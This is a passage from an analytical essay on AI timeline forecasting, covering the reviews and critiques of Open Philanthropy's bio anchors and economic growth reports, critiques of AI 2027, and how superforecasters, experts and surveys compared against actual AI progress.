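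Yudkowsky was mainly discussing forecasts and grants from before ChatGPT, while Sacks was discussing public opinion and regulation in 2025, so the two charges could both be true. Open Philanthropy could have published dates that were too late and also paid for too much alarm about the risks.

Both critics could be right about the same grants if the funder had favoured people with moderate views. Suppose 100 forecasters have dates spread evenly from 2025 to 2125, and a funder supports only the 30 or so whose dates fall between 2040 and 2070. The funded forecasts will all be within 15 years of 2055 because of how the grantees were chosen, whatever the true date is. If TAI arrives in 2032, all of the funded forecasts will be too late.

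Karnofsky wrote in 2021 that he could sympathise with estimates of a 25% to 75% chance of transformative AI by 2060, but would struggle to understand anyone outside that range. There is no record of Open Philanthropy using this range to choose grantees, and it did not entirely exclude people with much more extreme views, since it gave a grant to MIRI.

Shah agreed with Yudkowsky that the dates in bio anchors were too late, though Matthew Barnett still considered a median of about 2050 reasonable. Nobody can be sure who is right until transformative AI arrives. If funding was the main reason for late dates, people with less reason to please Open Philanthropy should have forecast AI progress better. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament did worse than bio anchors on at least one important question. They expected the most expensive AI training run to cost only $35 million in 2024 and $100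 million in 2030, while bio anchors had predicted $1 billion runs by 2025.

Yudkowsky suspected that the superforecasters, too, had sensed what Open Philanthropy wanted. Schukraft said Open Philanthropy had not specifically funded the tournament, which ended in October 2022. Two months later, however, Open Philanthropy recommended $6.3 million for the institute's future research. The organisers might have hoped for that money, but forecasters trying to please Open Philanthropy would presumably have stayed closer to its published figures.

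Yudkowsky suggested that the funder might secretly have wanted the forecasters to be more conservative than its own staff, although he also thought it somewhat more likely than before that they had been honest and wrong. Another participant replied that one could just as easily invent a reason for the funder to want the opposite, since more extreme forecasts would have made its own look moderate.

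Jacob Steinhardt, the Open Philanthropy adviser who had endorsed Epoch, also commissioned forecasts of AI progress, and they were much too low as well. A participant had looked for this project among Open Philanthropy's grants, found nothing and assumed the money came from elsewhere. Steinhardt corrected the participant, saying that Open Philanthropy had funded the forecasts, probably by paying the forecasting company Hypermind directly.

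## How much outside criticism did the models get, and what did it change?

Open Philanthropy asked academics and other researchers to review its reports on AI before it offered prizes for criticism. Karnofsky relied on those reviews in his 2021 essay on timelines, where he answered an imagined sceptic who finds the discussion small, homogeneous and insular. The sceptic suspects that smart people are telling themselves a story about their place in history, and wants hundreds or thousands of experts to examine the arguments and agree before Karnofsky comes back with them. Karnofsky accepted that the discussion was small, homogeneous and insular, and had sometimes felt the way the sceptic did, but he gave three reasons for not waiting.

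### Karnofsky's case for not waiting

Karnofsky's first argument was that waiting decades for a field to mature could waste the years when preparation would help most. He compared transformative AI to a slower COVID-19 pandemic with higher stakes, in which the best available analysis already pointed to danger but institutions had no routine for acting on it. This argument looks stronger now because AI has advanced faster than the 2021 forecasts implied. But it is a reason to act on an uncertain forecast, not evidence that the forecast is right, so even someone who thought the network had made large shared errors could fully accept it.

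His second reason was Cunningham's law, the internet joke that the best way to get a right answer is to post a wrong one. He and his colleagues had first tried talking to AI researchers and economists, but could not state their arguments precisely enough for anyone to refute them. So they wrote technical reports, commissioned reviews and published the results. He reasoned that if the best critics still found the subject too silly to discuss, making the ideas better known might draw them in.

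Publication drew outside criticism, including the volunteer-written *Red Teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines*. But the most damaging error in Cotra's bio anchors report, the rate of algorithmic progress, took years to correct. According to Astral Codex Ten, the blogger nostalgebraist questioned that rate almost as an aside, in a critique mainly about hardware. About two years after the report, Marius Hobbhahn correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra had assumed. John Crox made the first full comparison with the data in 2025.

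Karnofsky's third reason was that a rule of waiting for experts to agree would prevent anyone from acting early on an important problem. He compared it to a charity evaluator that insists on randomised trials and so misses some of its best opportunities. He thought some risk of self-delusion was acceptable, provided that people had first searched hard for flaws. But anyone with an unusual belief and long reports to support it could use the same defence, so its weight depends on who searched for flaws and what happened when they found any.

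### Who reviewed the reports

According to Karnofsky, machine learning researchers reviewed bio anchors, economists reviewed Davidson's report on economic growth, and academics who study uncertainty and probability reviewed his report on semi-informative priors. Open Philanthropy chose the reviewers and published their reviews. Karnofsky wrote that it had "commissioned" the reviews but did not mention fees.

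Neuroscientists reviewed Carlsmith's report on the brain's computing power before Open Philanthropy began planning to publish reviews, so it released notes on more than 20 conversations with experts instead of the reviews. David Roodman's model of long-run economic growth and Muehlhauser's history of past AI forecasts, both listed in Karnofsky's table, were not reviewed. Much of Roodman's analysis reappeared in Davidson's growth report, where reviewers could examine it. Karnofsky used Muehlhauser's history to answer the worry that current AI forecasts were hype, because it supported the claim that people exaggerate how badly early forecasters overhyped AI.

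Open Philanthropy sometimes picked reviewers who were likely to disagree with each other. The reviewers of Carlsmith's later report on the risk from power-seeking AI included Thorstad, the philosopher who went on to criticise Open Philanthropy's contest, and Nate Soares of MIRI.

Karnofsky acknowledged significant disagreements in some of the reviews, but wrote that none seemed to show a report contradicting a clear consensus of experts. He argued in the same essay that no field of experts on the subject existed, so the reports could hardly have contradicted such a consensus. The reviewers' opinions of the arguments are more informative.

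### Semi-informative priors

Davidson's priors received three reviews, one from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, one from the economist Robin Hanson, and one written jointly by the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser. The draft put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 1% to 17%, with a central estimate of about 7%.

Hájek and Strasser objected that the draft's 7.3% was too precise, given how vague the question was and how many judgment calls were involved. They preferred a wider range and said that perhaps no exact probability was justified.

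Halpern thought 7% was as reasonable as any other single figure, but wouldn't bet on it. A single probability cannot distinguish a coin known to be fair from one people know nothing about, since both would get 50%. He also thought the probability mattered less than the decisions it would inform, which the report did not analyse.

Davidson replied with an example in which investing in AI safety is worth 3 if AGI is near and nothing if it is far away, while not investing is worth 1 in either case. Of five equally weighted views, one holds that AGI is near and four that it is far. Investing then has an expected value of only 3/5, so someone maximising expected value should not invest. But the greatest possible regret is 2 for not investing and 1 for investing, so someone minimising their worst regret should invest. Halpern's objection could therefore have changed what a funder did without changing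 the forecast. Davidson agreed that this deserved more study, but said it would take a much more ambitious report.

Hanson's *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) opened with a complaint about mathematical papers that scatter their key assumptions through the text. His main worry was that Davidson's model was least reliable for early dates, the dates the report focused on. For example, suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time between 2060 and 2100. A model that assumes a constant yearly chance from 2020 could match the median of 2080 and still give AGI a 17% chance by 2036, when the true chance is zero.

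Davidson kept the method in the published version. He dropped the decimal place but hardly widened the range, which became 1% to 18%. He also marked two passages as edited for clarity in response to Halpern.

In 2022, a reader who compared the reviews with Karnofsky's essay judged all three strongly negative, in the sense that anyone who agreed with them would not use the report as Karnofsky had. That slightly overstates how negative Halpern's review was, since he called the report the most serious attempt at the question he had seen. The reader added that outside experts would have known better what to write if Karnofsky had explained why the existing objections hadn't persuaded him.

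### Explosive growth

In *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, Davidson (2021) asked whether the world economy could grow by 30% a year, about ten times its recent rate. Cotra's strict definition of TAI required growth almost that fast, so if economics ruled out such growth, it would also rule out her dates. Davidson gave explosive growth at least a 10% chance this century, based on an over 30% chance that human-level AI would arrive in time and an over one in three chance that explosive growth would follow.

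Five people reviewed the final version. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked at the FTX Future Fund, and Ege Erdil, then a Metaculus forecaster, found little to disagree with. The other three were academic economists. Benjamin Jones thought 30% growth very unlikely, Dietrich Vollrath put the chance at about zero, and Paul Gaggl found it conceivable for a few decades. The two most favourable reviews came from the two people closest to the network, though with only five reviewers that would happen by chance one time in ten.

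In *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, Jones first questioned Davidson's historical argument that because growth had once risen tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, another tenfold rise was possible. Jones pointed out that if ancient growth was really 0.03%, the same history would show a hundredfold rise and appear to support 300% growth. History clearly shows that growth can rise by about three percentage points. Davidson agreed that this weakened his argument, but he thought an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to wrongly dismiss 3% growth.

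Jones's main objection was that the tasks machines still do badly become bottlenecks for growth. As machines become very good at a task, its price falls and it becomes a smaller part of the economy. In 2018 a farmer with one combine harvester gathered 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours, yet agriculture now makes up only about 2% of American output. Jones calculated that if AI did half of all tasks infinitely well, income per person would rise by just 50%.

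Davidson got a fourfold increase from what he understood to be a standard assumption. Economists often write output as

Y = [½A^ρ + ½H^ρ]^(1/ρ),

where A is the output of the tasks AI does, H is the output of the rest, and a negative ρ means that one is a poor substitute for the other. As A grows without limit, A^ρ shrinks to zero and Y approaches (½)^(1/ρ) × H. With ρ at −½, that is 4H. Jones's 50% would need a ρ of about −1.7. At 30% growth a year, the economy would reach Davidson's limit in about five years and Jones's in about 18 months. To keep growing at that rate, AI would then have to take over further tasks.

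Davidson thought it might do so, for instance by inventing ways to extend life or by controlling robots. Neither revised the 10% by the end of the exchange, but Jones found 30% growth more plausible if it lasted only about a decade, and Davidson agreed that it became less plausible the longer it lasted.

In *Comments on GWP Growth*, the economist Anton Korinek reviewed an earlier draft and challenged the question, asking "growth in what?" Standard statistics count what humans consume and invest. Korinek imagined an island of humans that sells oil to an island of AIs. The AI economy almost doubles every year, but its services are only a small part of what humans buy, so human output rises modestly. An AI takeoff could therefore happen without explosive growth in the usual figures. Korinek considered this one of the central scenarios.

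His review changed the report more visibly than the other reviews did. Davidson rewrote parts of it to discuss all the inputs an economy can accumulate, instead of just capital and labour, and made clear that every growth model might omit something important. But the main question was still whether world output would grow by 30% a year. In his later exchange with Jones, Davidson said he wanted to distinguish more clearly between human and AI output in future.

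### Bio anchors

The reviews of bio anchors were mostly milder. One of the more critical came from Roodman, who worked at Open Philanthropy itself. According to *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, he read a draft in April 2020 and objected that Cotra averaged several frameworks that contradicted each other. He thought that they all measured the same thing and that she should therefore multiply their probability distributions together and rescale the result.

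Suppose one framework estimates that TAI needs 10^30 operations and another 10^36, each give or take a factor of ten. Averaging the two distributions produces two separate peaks. Multiplying them produces a single narrow peak at 10^33, which is very unlikely under either framework. Commenters defended Cotra by arguing that her anchors were rival hypotheses about which kind of TAI would come first, at most one of which could be right. This is the better reading of her model, and the published version kept the average.

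None of the reviews corrected Cotra's estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress. She had relied mainly on one paper by Hernandez and Brown, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had halved about every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. She knew of one other systematic study, by Katja Grace, but did not read it closely and relied partly on Paul Christiano's knowledge of its results. She then lowered the rate, reasoning that researchers can improve faster on a narrow test than on something as broad as TAI. The actual rate was about 200% a year. Later research found that progress was much slower on easy tasks like matching AlexNet than at the frontier of AI.

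### What invited review tends to miss

This error was within the frame, meaning the question and method a report takes for granted, and was the kind an invited reviewer should be able to find. Cotra had pointed out that she had spent the least time on this part. But the reviewers had limited time. Gaggl spent about seven hours on his review, and Korinek did not go through the whole growth report in detail. The reviewer who answered *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, about Davidson's later model, read the summaries and a few technical parts closely and skimmed the rest. A reviewer can find an unconvincing argument this way, but may not notice that an input rests on one paper.

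Errors in a project's basic premise are harder to correct. Open Philanthropy chose economists to review the work on growth and probability experts to review the work on priors, so each could check their own area, but nobody was responsible for checking whether forecasting from computation made sense. People who reject a project's premise are also less likely to agree to review it.

Open Philanthropy asked reviewers whether the central question made sense, and both Korinek and Halpern raised problems with it. But they were commenting on nearly finished reports, when an author could quickly add a caveat but would have to start again to answer a different question. According to the form Korinek filled in, Davidson would probably publish if "no game-changing considerations" came up, and an interesting objection to the question could easily fail to meet that standard.

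The FTX Future Fund tried to give outsiders more influence over the outcome. In its 2022 contest, it offered $500,000 for analysis that moved its estimate of the chance of AGI by 2043 from 20% down to 10% or up to 45%. Work could also win a prize by informing a panel of superforecasters chosen by an outside company. After FTX collapsed, Beckstead, who had helped run the contest, wrote that the fund was very unlikely to pay any prizes.

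### Yudkowsky on biological comparisons

Critics who chose their own subject could directly challenge a model's basic approach. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021), Yudkowsky argued that the computation used by brains or evolution is a poor guide to how much a machine needs, because a better design can do the same work with far less. He noted that in the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec had used a comparison with the brain to predict human-level AI by about 2010. Yudkowsky also thought that if current methods would take until the 2050s, someone would probably find a better approach first.

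Karnofsky replied that he used bio anchors more to set a rough limit on the date than to pinpoint it. If existing methods would succeed with enough computation, a more efficient method could only make TAI arrive sooner. This answers part of the objection, but it also implies that TAI should probably arrive earlier than the model's median. Karnofsky himself gave TAI even odds of arriving by 2060, five years later than the date he took from bio anchors, partly because he also considered other evidence.

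Alexander's 2026 retrospective in Astral Codex Ten found that Yudkowsky had been right to expect earlier dates, but that the new approach he expected had not appeared. AI had mostly improved through more computation and better algorithms, as Cotra had assumed. Her very high and very low anchors roughly cancelled out, so keeping only the most plausible one would barely have changed her date.

The rate of progress mattered much more. Cotra and Davidson expected the effective computation available for training to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it actually grew by a factor of 10.7. A trillionfold increase takes about 22 years at the first rate and 12 at the second. Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's version of the model and got a prediction of AGI in 2030. This suggests the framework could have produced a much better forecast with better inputs.

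*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that Yudkowsky's point about method still holds and that Cotra was seriously wrong about how much computation AGI requires. The measured rates of progress can't settle the dispute, because nobody will know how much is required until AGI exists. Yudkowsky later said that his essay had roughly no effect on Open Philanthropy.

Jennifer Lin made a more specific objection in *A Review of the Bio Anchors Report*, an entry in a red-teaming contest. Cotra used the computation evolution performed as a rough upper limit on what TAI could need. Lin replied that this limit holds only if researchers can define a set of possible designs that they can search efficiently and that includes a successful one. Nobody knew how to do that. Her objection gave a possible reason to expect TAI later, whereas Yudkowsky had concluded it would come sooner.

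### titotal on *AI 2027*

In June 2025, a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the timeline models behind *AI 2027*. One of them extended METR's time horizons until AI could do the work of the best human programmers. In one version of the trend, each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, n doublings take

10T × (1 − 0.9^n) months.

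This cannot exceed 10T, so if T is 4 months, the horizon becomes infinite within 40 months wherever it starts. Suppose the target is a working month of 167 hours. AI with a one-hour horizon would reach it in 22 months, and AI with a one-second horizon in 35. Starting with a horizon 3,600 times shorter delays the predicted date by only 13 months, compared with 47 if every doubling took 4 months. titotal argued that a curve like this predicts an early date almost regardless of the data, and that the forecasters had too little evidence for choosing it.

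Lifland accepted some of titotal's corrections but defended the general shape of the curve. He argued that AI that could do everything humans do could finish tasks of any length, so its horizon would have to become infinite at some point. By the end of 2025, his team had replaced the model and Kokotajlo's forecast had moved later. Events had also fallen behind the scenario, so the critique alone does not explain the later date.

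By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues favoured a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. This method is much less sensitive to this kind of acceleration, but Kokotajlo still got an early date from it. The weakness titotal had found in the model was real, but it is not evidence for a late date.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor questioned how quickly even very capable AI would change the world. They distinguished inventing a method from developing products and getting people to use them, and argued that adoption limits the speed of the whole process. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to reorganise their buildings and working practices to suit it. Narayanan and Kapoor expected hospitals and other cautious institutions to take up AI slowly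 too.

If they are right, forecasts of TAI change more than forecasts of AI's abilities. Suppose AI can do most jobs by 2030 but employers take 20 years to adopt it. TAI is defined by its effect on the world, so it might not arrive until about 2050. The Automated Coder would still arrive on the same date, because that date depends only on what AI can do inside one company.

Defenders of *AI 2027* replied that AI companies can use their own systems immediately, which could speed up AI research long before most businesses adopt them. Later in 2025, people from both sides published a list of points they agreed on. One was that AI able to do everything humans can would not be a normal technology. They still disagreed about how soon to expect it.

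Jones had made much the same case to Davidson four years earlier. He expected doctors, lawyers and government workers to resist AI that threatened their jobs, and noted that most people live in countries that do not fully use existing technology. Davidson accepted that politics could delay growth significantly, but thought a region that allowed full automation would grow so fast that others would copy it or fall far behind. In his report, he noted that electrification took Britain and the United States about 70 years and would take 7 years at ten times the speed. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that institutions could ever adapt that quickly.

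### What the criticism changed

The table sorts the critics by their links to the network when they wrote their criticism. Critics at the edge of the network wrote for the same forums or had influenced its work, but did not work for any of its main organisations.

| Critic | Position | Main objection | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman | Inside | Bio anchors averages contradictory frameworks | None |
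| Yudkowsky | Inside | Biology is a poor guide to what machines need | None, by his account |
| Hanson | Edge | The priors are least reliable for early dates | No clear change |
| Lin | Edge | Evolution may not set an upper limit | No clear change |
| titotal | Edge | The accelerating curve outweighs the data | Contributed to a change of method |
| Hájek and Strasser | Outside | The priors are too precise | At most, the rounding |
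| Halpern | Outside | One probability hides how little people know | Wording |
| Jones | Outside | Bottlenecks would limit growth | A partial concession, but the same number |
| Korinek | Outside | World output may be the wrong measure | Wording and added caveats |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Outside | Adoption will be slow | A joint statement, but no clear change to forecasts |

No outside academic in the table clearly changed a headline probability. The strongest example of criticism changing a method is titotal's. Unlike most of the invited reviewers, titotal had the forecasters' published code, and so could run the model with different inputs and show how little the answer changed.

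## Did more independent forecasters predict AI progress any better?

If the network's shared assumptions misled it, people who did not share them should have made better forecasts. Nobody can test this on TAI yet, but forecasters inside and outside the network also predicted AI's test scores, training costs and revenue, and many of those results are now known.

This comparison can only reveal errors that one group made and the other did not. If the network's dates were five years too late and the outsiders' were eight years too late, the network would be more accurate but still five years off. It is also hard to find forecasters who were not influenced by the network's work, since Open Philanthropy made its reports public.

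### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The most careful comparison began in June 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts to forecast threats to humanity, including AI. The experts typically worked in universities, research laboratories or think tanks, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). Everyone first forecast alone, then worked in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Finally, each superforecaster team merged with an expert team, and the members debated again and submitted new individual forecasts. Most participants spent dozens of hours forecasting and debating, and the institute offered prizes for accuracy and for persuasive explanations.

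Open Philanthropy did not specifically fund the tournament, but it recommended a large grant to the institute soon afterwards. The superforecasters were probably the more independent group, because they had earned their reputations on geopolitical and economic questions. But they were not cut off from the network, since some teams cited bio anchors and Karnofsky's forecasts in their written arguments.

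Four months of debate did little to bring the two groups' forecasts together. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that the superforecasters' final median date for a system that could pass a two-hour Turing test and three other tests was 2060, while the AI experts' was 2046. The standard deviation of the superforecasters' dates fell by 38%, but among the AI experts it rose by 35%. Only nine AI experts answered, so one or two people could have caused that increase.

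The superforecasters' views on more distant dates were not very stable. In a survey after the tournament, 38% agreed that AGI would arrive within 50 years, but only 26% gave it at least an even chance by 2070.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group had given to the actual results on four tests of AI.

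| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (school mathematics contests) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI systems reached the gold standard at the Olympiad in July 2025. The institute gives the superforecasters' forecast for this as 2.3%. People sometimes quote it as 1%, but the institute's 1% figure is for a different question, whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists.

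Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. On the four questions, the experts' probabilities were 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7 times the superforecasters'. If the questions were independent, these ratios would multiply to odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But better language models probably helped with all four, so the four questions may be closer to a single test, with odds of perhaps 2 or 4 to 1.

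Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as energy and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. The superforecasters were more cautious, which made them less accurate on AI but more accurate on climate technology. For example, they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts might therefore have done better on AI partly because they generally expect technology to advance quickly.

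Individuals in both groups did no better than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributed this partly to the many questions about things that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, so the participants' errors at least partly cancelled out.

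### The cost of the largest training run

Some of the tournament's questions matched inputs to bio anchors, so Cotra's estimates can be compared directly with those of outsiders. They differed most clearly on the cost of the largest training run, which the superforecasters put at $35 million for 2024 and Cotra put at $1 billion for 2025.

*Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* estimated that training GPT-4 in 2022 cost about $50 million. By that estimate, the cost of the largest training run had already passed the superforecasters' figure for 2024 in the year they made the forecast, although OpenAI had not yet released GPT-4.

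Companies rarely publish their training costs, so it is harder to say how close Cotra came. The forecasts can be compared by the factor by which each missed. Ignoring the one-year difference between them, the $35 million forecast and Cotra's $1 billion forecast would be equally wrong if the true cost was about $190 million, and Cotra's would be closer if it was higher. Scott Alexander's later comparison found her fairly close on spending, which suggests that she did better. However, in 2022, after technology shares fell, she thought a billion-dollar run by 2025 a little less likely than before. A year later, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she again thought it probable.

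Many tournament participants started from current costs and applied a modest multiplier. Some thought costs had stayed around $10 million for years, or that companies were cutting back. Cotra, by contrast, worked from recent growth in spending and what companies like Google could afford. The superforecasters' approach was reasonable for something that changes slowly, but it worked poorly for an industry about to spend much more.

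Debate seems to have made the experts' forecasts worse. A reader of Cotra's post looked up the tournament's figures for 2030 and found that the experts started much higher than the superforecasters, then lowered their estimates after discussion. The superforecasters raised theirs only slightly, and both groups ended at roughly $100 million to $180 million. Another reader attributed this to groupthink among superforecasters, who might learn to defer to each other because other superforecasters are usually right. This was only an impression, but outsiders can also make correlated errors.

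In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar put the superforecasters' figures into Cotra's model. The median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to about 2090, and the chance that somebody could afford the necessary computation by 2050 fell from 46% to 20%. Most of the difference came from spending and hardware prices. The superforecasters expected spending on the largest run to double every 8.4 years, compared with 2.5 years in Cotra's model. If transformative AI arrives well before 2050, using these more independent inputs would have made Cotra's forecast much worse.

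The superforecasters came closer than Cotra on algorithmic progress, where she made her largest error, but they may have had an easier question. Cotra expected the computation needed for a given result to halve every 2 to 3.5 years. The superforecasters' forecasts implied 1.6 years, and Epoch AI estimated 0.75 years from past data. However, the tournament question covered only image classification, while Cotra had deliberately assumed slower progress because TAI involves a broader range of tasks. Hadshar estimated that the same adjustment would turn the superforecasters' 1.6 years into about 2.7, which is within Cotra's range.

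### Steinhardt's forecasts

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt commissioned superforecasters at Hypermind to predict AI's scores on several tests. Their forecasts provide another comparison, though Steinhardt was an insider. According to *Hypermind — AI Forecasting*, Open Philanthropy recommended a $147,180 contract with the company in March 2021, probably to pay for this work.

The forecasters expected the best score on MATH to be about 13% by June 2022, and it was 50%. They expected 57% on MMLU, and the best score was 68%. But they slightly overestimated how well AI would recognise images that someone had altered to fool it.

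Steinhardt had been even more cautious about MATH than the forecasters he hired. He then made his own predictions for June 2023, which proved much better. In Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), he reported that the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, where the 50th would be exactly his median. He ranked the forecasters as follows:

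1. Metaculus, by a small margin
2. Steinhardt himself
3. The tournament's AI experts
4. The tournament's superforecasters
5. Hypermind's forecasters

The ranking is provisional because it is based on two tests and Steinhardt was judging his own work. The tournament's questions were about 2024 rather than 2023, so he had to judge its participants partly by comparing their forecasts with newer ones from Metaculus.

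Even so, links to the network don't neatly explain the ranking. A public website whose users mostly had no known link to the network came first, and an Open Philanthropy adviser came a close second. Experience of AI seems to have mattered more. In their first forecasts for MATH, for instance, the tournament's superforecasters gave only a 5% chance to a score above 55% in 2024. Steinhardt thought they had failed to anticipate Minerva, a Google model that raised the record from 7% to 50% in July 2022, around the time they were making those forecasts.

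Hypermind's poor result may also be weak evidence about independent forecasters in general. Someone who took part in both contests thought Hypermind's forecasters were less well informed. This person also recalled that the website limited how much uncertainty they could express, and that it displayed current scores, which might have drawn people towards low answers.

The contests also influenced each other. At least one participant in the Persuasion Tournament cited Steinhardt's first results as a warning not to underestimate AI again. This probably improved the forecast, but it made the tournament a less independent check on his contest.

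### Open Philanthropy's Metaculus tournament

Open Philanthropy commissioned a broader set of forecasts from Metaculus in 2019. It also recommended a $121,124 contract with Hypermind to run the same questions. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 of 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023.

Metaculus users underestimated AI's test scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Overall, the forecasts showed no bias towards fast or slow progress. But some of the measures had little to do with AI. For example, one question about computing power was about the world's top supercomputers, many of which run scientific simulations.

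The forecasts were not very accurate. About 70% were better than treating every outcome in the allowed range as equally likely, which would score zero. But the average score across all the forecasts was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for similar questions across the whole site. A mixed group of top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts had scored 1.77 on an earlier set of questions. This hints that knowledge of AI helped, but only 11 numerical questions in the earlier set had answers, and they may have been easier.

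### Forecasts made since 2025

Insiders have continued to do fairly well. Early in 2025, 421 people forecast AI progress for the rest of the year in a survey that recruited mainly through the newsletter and social media posts of a group called AI Digest. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that Cotra came third. The median forecasts were mostly close to the results, but were too low for AI's score on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. The respondents had chosen to take part and tended to expect AGI fairly soon, so they were hardly a sample of independent opinion.

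By most measures, AI progressed more slowly than *AI 2027* predicted. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that progress on the scenario's numerical predictions was about 65% of the forecast pace, and later raised that estimate to about 75%. At 75%, a change forecast to take a year would take 16 months. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work, but they had published specific numbers that anyone could check.

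In October 2026, Todd scored a wider range of forecasts from the previous 18 months, including his own and some from a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Todd belongs to the network, having written 80,000 Hours' review of timelines.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
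| METR time horizon at 80% reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd's forecasts for the first two tests were higher than most people's, so the typical forecaster missed by even more. He concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress most, and that AI experts had underestimated it by less. The leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. When they predicted a development within six months, someone who expected it in six to 18 months would have done well.

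Company leaders are among the least independent forecasters. They see models before release, decide how much to spend on the next ones, and benefit when investors expect rapid progress. Their good record suggests that inside information helped forecasters more than independence did during this period, even though they had an incentive to exaggerate. It also makes the network's closeness to the industry a less likely explanation for its late dates, since listening to company leaders would have moved those dates earlier.

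*AI 2027*, though too fast on some things, was too slow on revenue. It projected that the leading AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

### The surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts' surveys are a partial outside check. Most respondents were outsiders, but people inside the network wrote the questions and analysed the answers. Epoch's staff gave these surveys little weight.

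AI researchers would not necessarily be good at forecasting. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the first survey, noted that experts on politics had done worse than crude extrapolation. Its reasons for optimism were that technologies such as computer hardware had improved quite regularly over long periods, and that averaging many answers reduces error. The survey also asked about milestones likely to arrive within a decade, so later readers could check the respondents' accuracy.

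In 2023, Cotra compared researchers' forecasts with actual AI progress on Planned Obsolescence. The researchers surveyed in 2016 had been reasonably accurate overall, but they expected too much progress in games and robotics and too little in language and programming. Those surveyed in 2022 did worse. They thought AI was years away from writing a high-school history essay or answering simple factual questions better than an expert, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do such things within months.

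The median forecast in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers was further off on mathematics. According to Todd, it was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of these in September 2026. Todd hadn't expected this either, and had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

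The surveys' dates for human-level AI also depend heavily on the method of analysis. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reported the 2023 survey's answers about tasks and occupations separately. The answers about tasks gave an even chance of human-level AI by 2047, while those about occupations gave much later dates. In a December 2024 reanalysis that combined the two questions, the median expert gave a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

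The same survey can therefore support an even chance by 2047 or a one in five chance by 2048. The experts also disagreed widely about the second figure. A quarter of them gave full automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance, and another quarter gave it more than 60%.

The 2047 date is close to those that Metaculus, Samotsvety and Cotra gave in 2022 and 2023, but much of this agreement disappears when the occupations question is included. The survey is therefore weaker outside confirmation of those dates than 2047 alone suggests. Nothing suggests that AI Impacts separated the questions to produce an early date, and it published both answers. The reanalysis may describe the researchers' opinions better, but it makes their forecast even later, and AI has kept advancing faster than they expected.

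### From test scores to transformative AI

Forecasters who predicted AI's test scores well may still be wrong about transformative AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away, and using the results to decide whose long-range forecasts to trust. The Persuasion Tournament offers little support for this approach so far, because the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on its short-range questions and their estimates of long-range risks. The more accurate participants therefore had no common view of the dangers, though this does not settle which timeline to believe.

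Economic effects are a particular gap in the evidence. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by late 2026. A forecaster could have greatly underestimated the speed of progress in mathematics and programming but been right that businesses would take a long time to change.

The period also favoured anyone who expected rapid progress, whatever their reasons. We cannot tell from a few years of surprises in one direction whether a forecaster has good judgment or is habitually optimistic. Someone who always gave the highest plausible forecast would have looked very skilled on the mathematics tests of 2022 to 2026, but much less so on the robotics and games questions of 2016.

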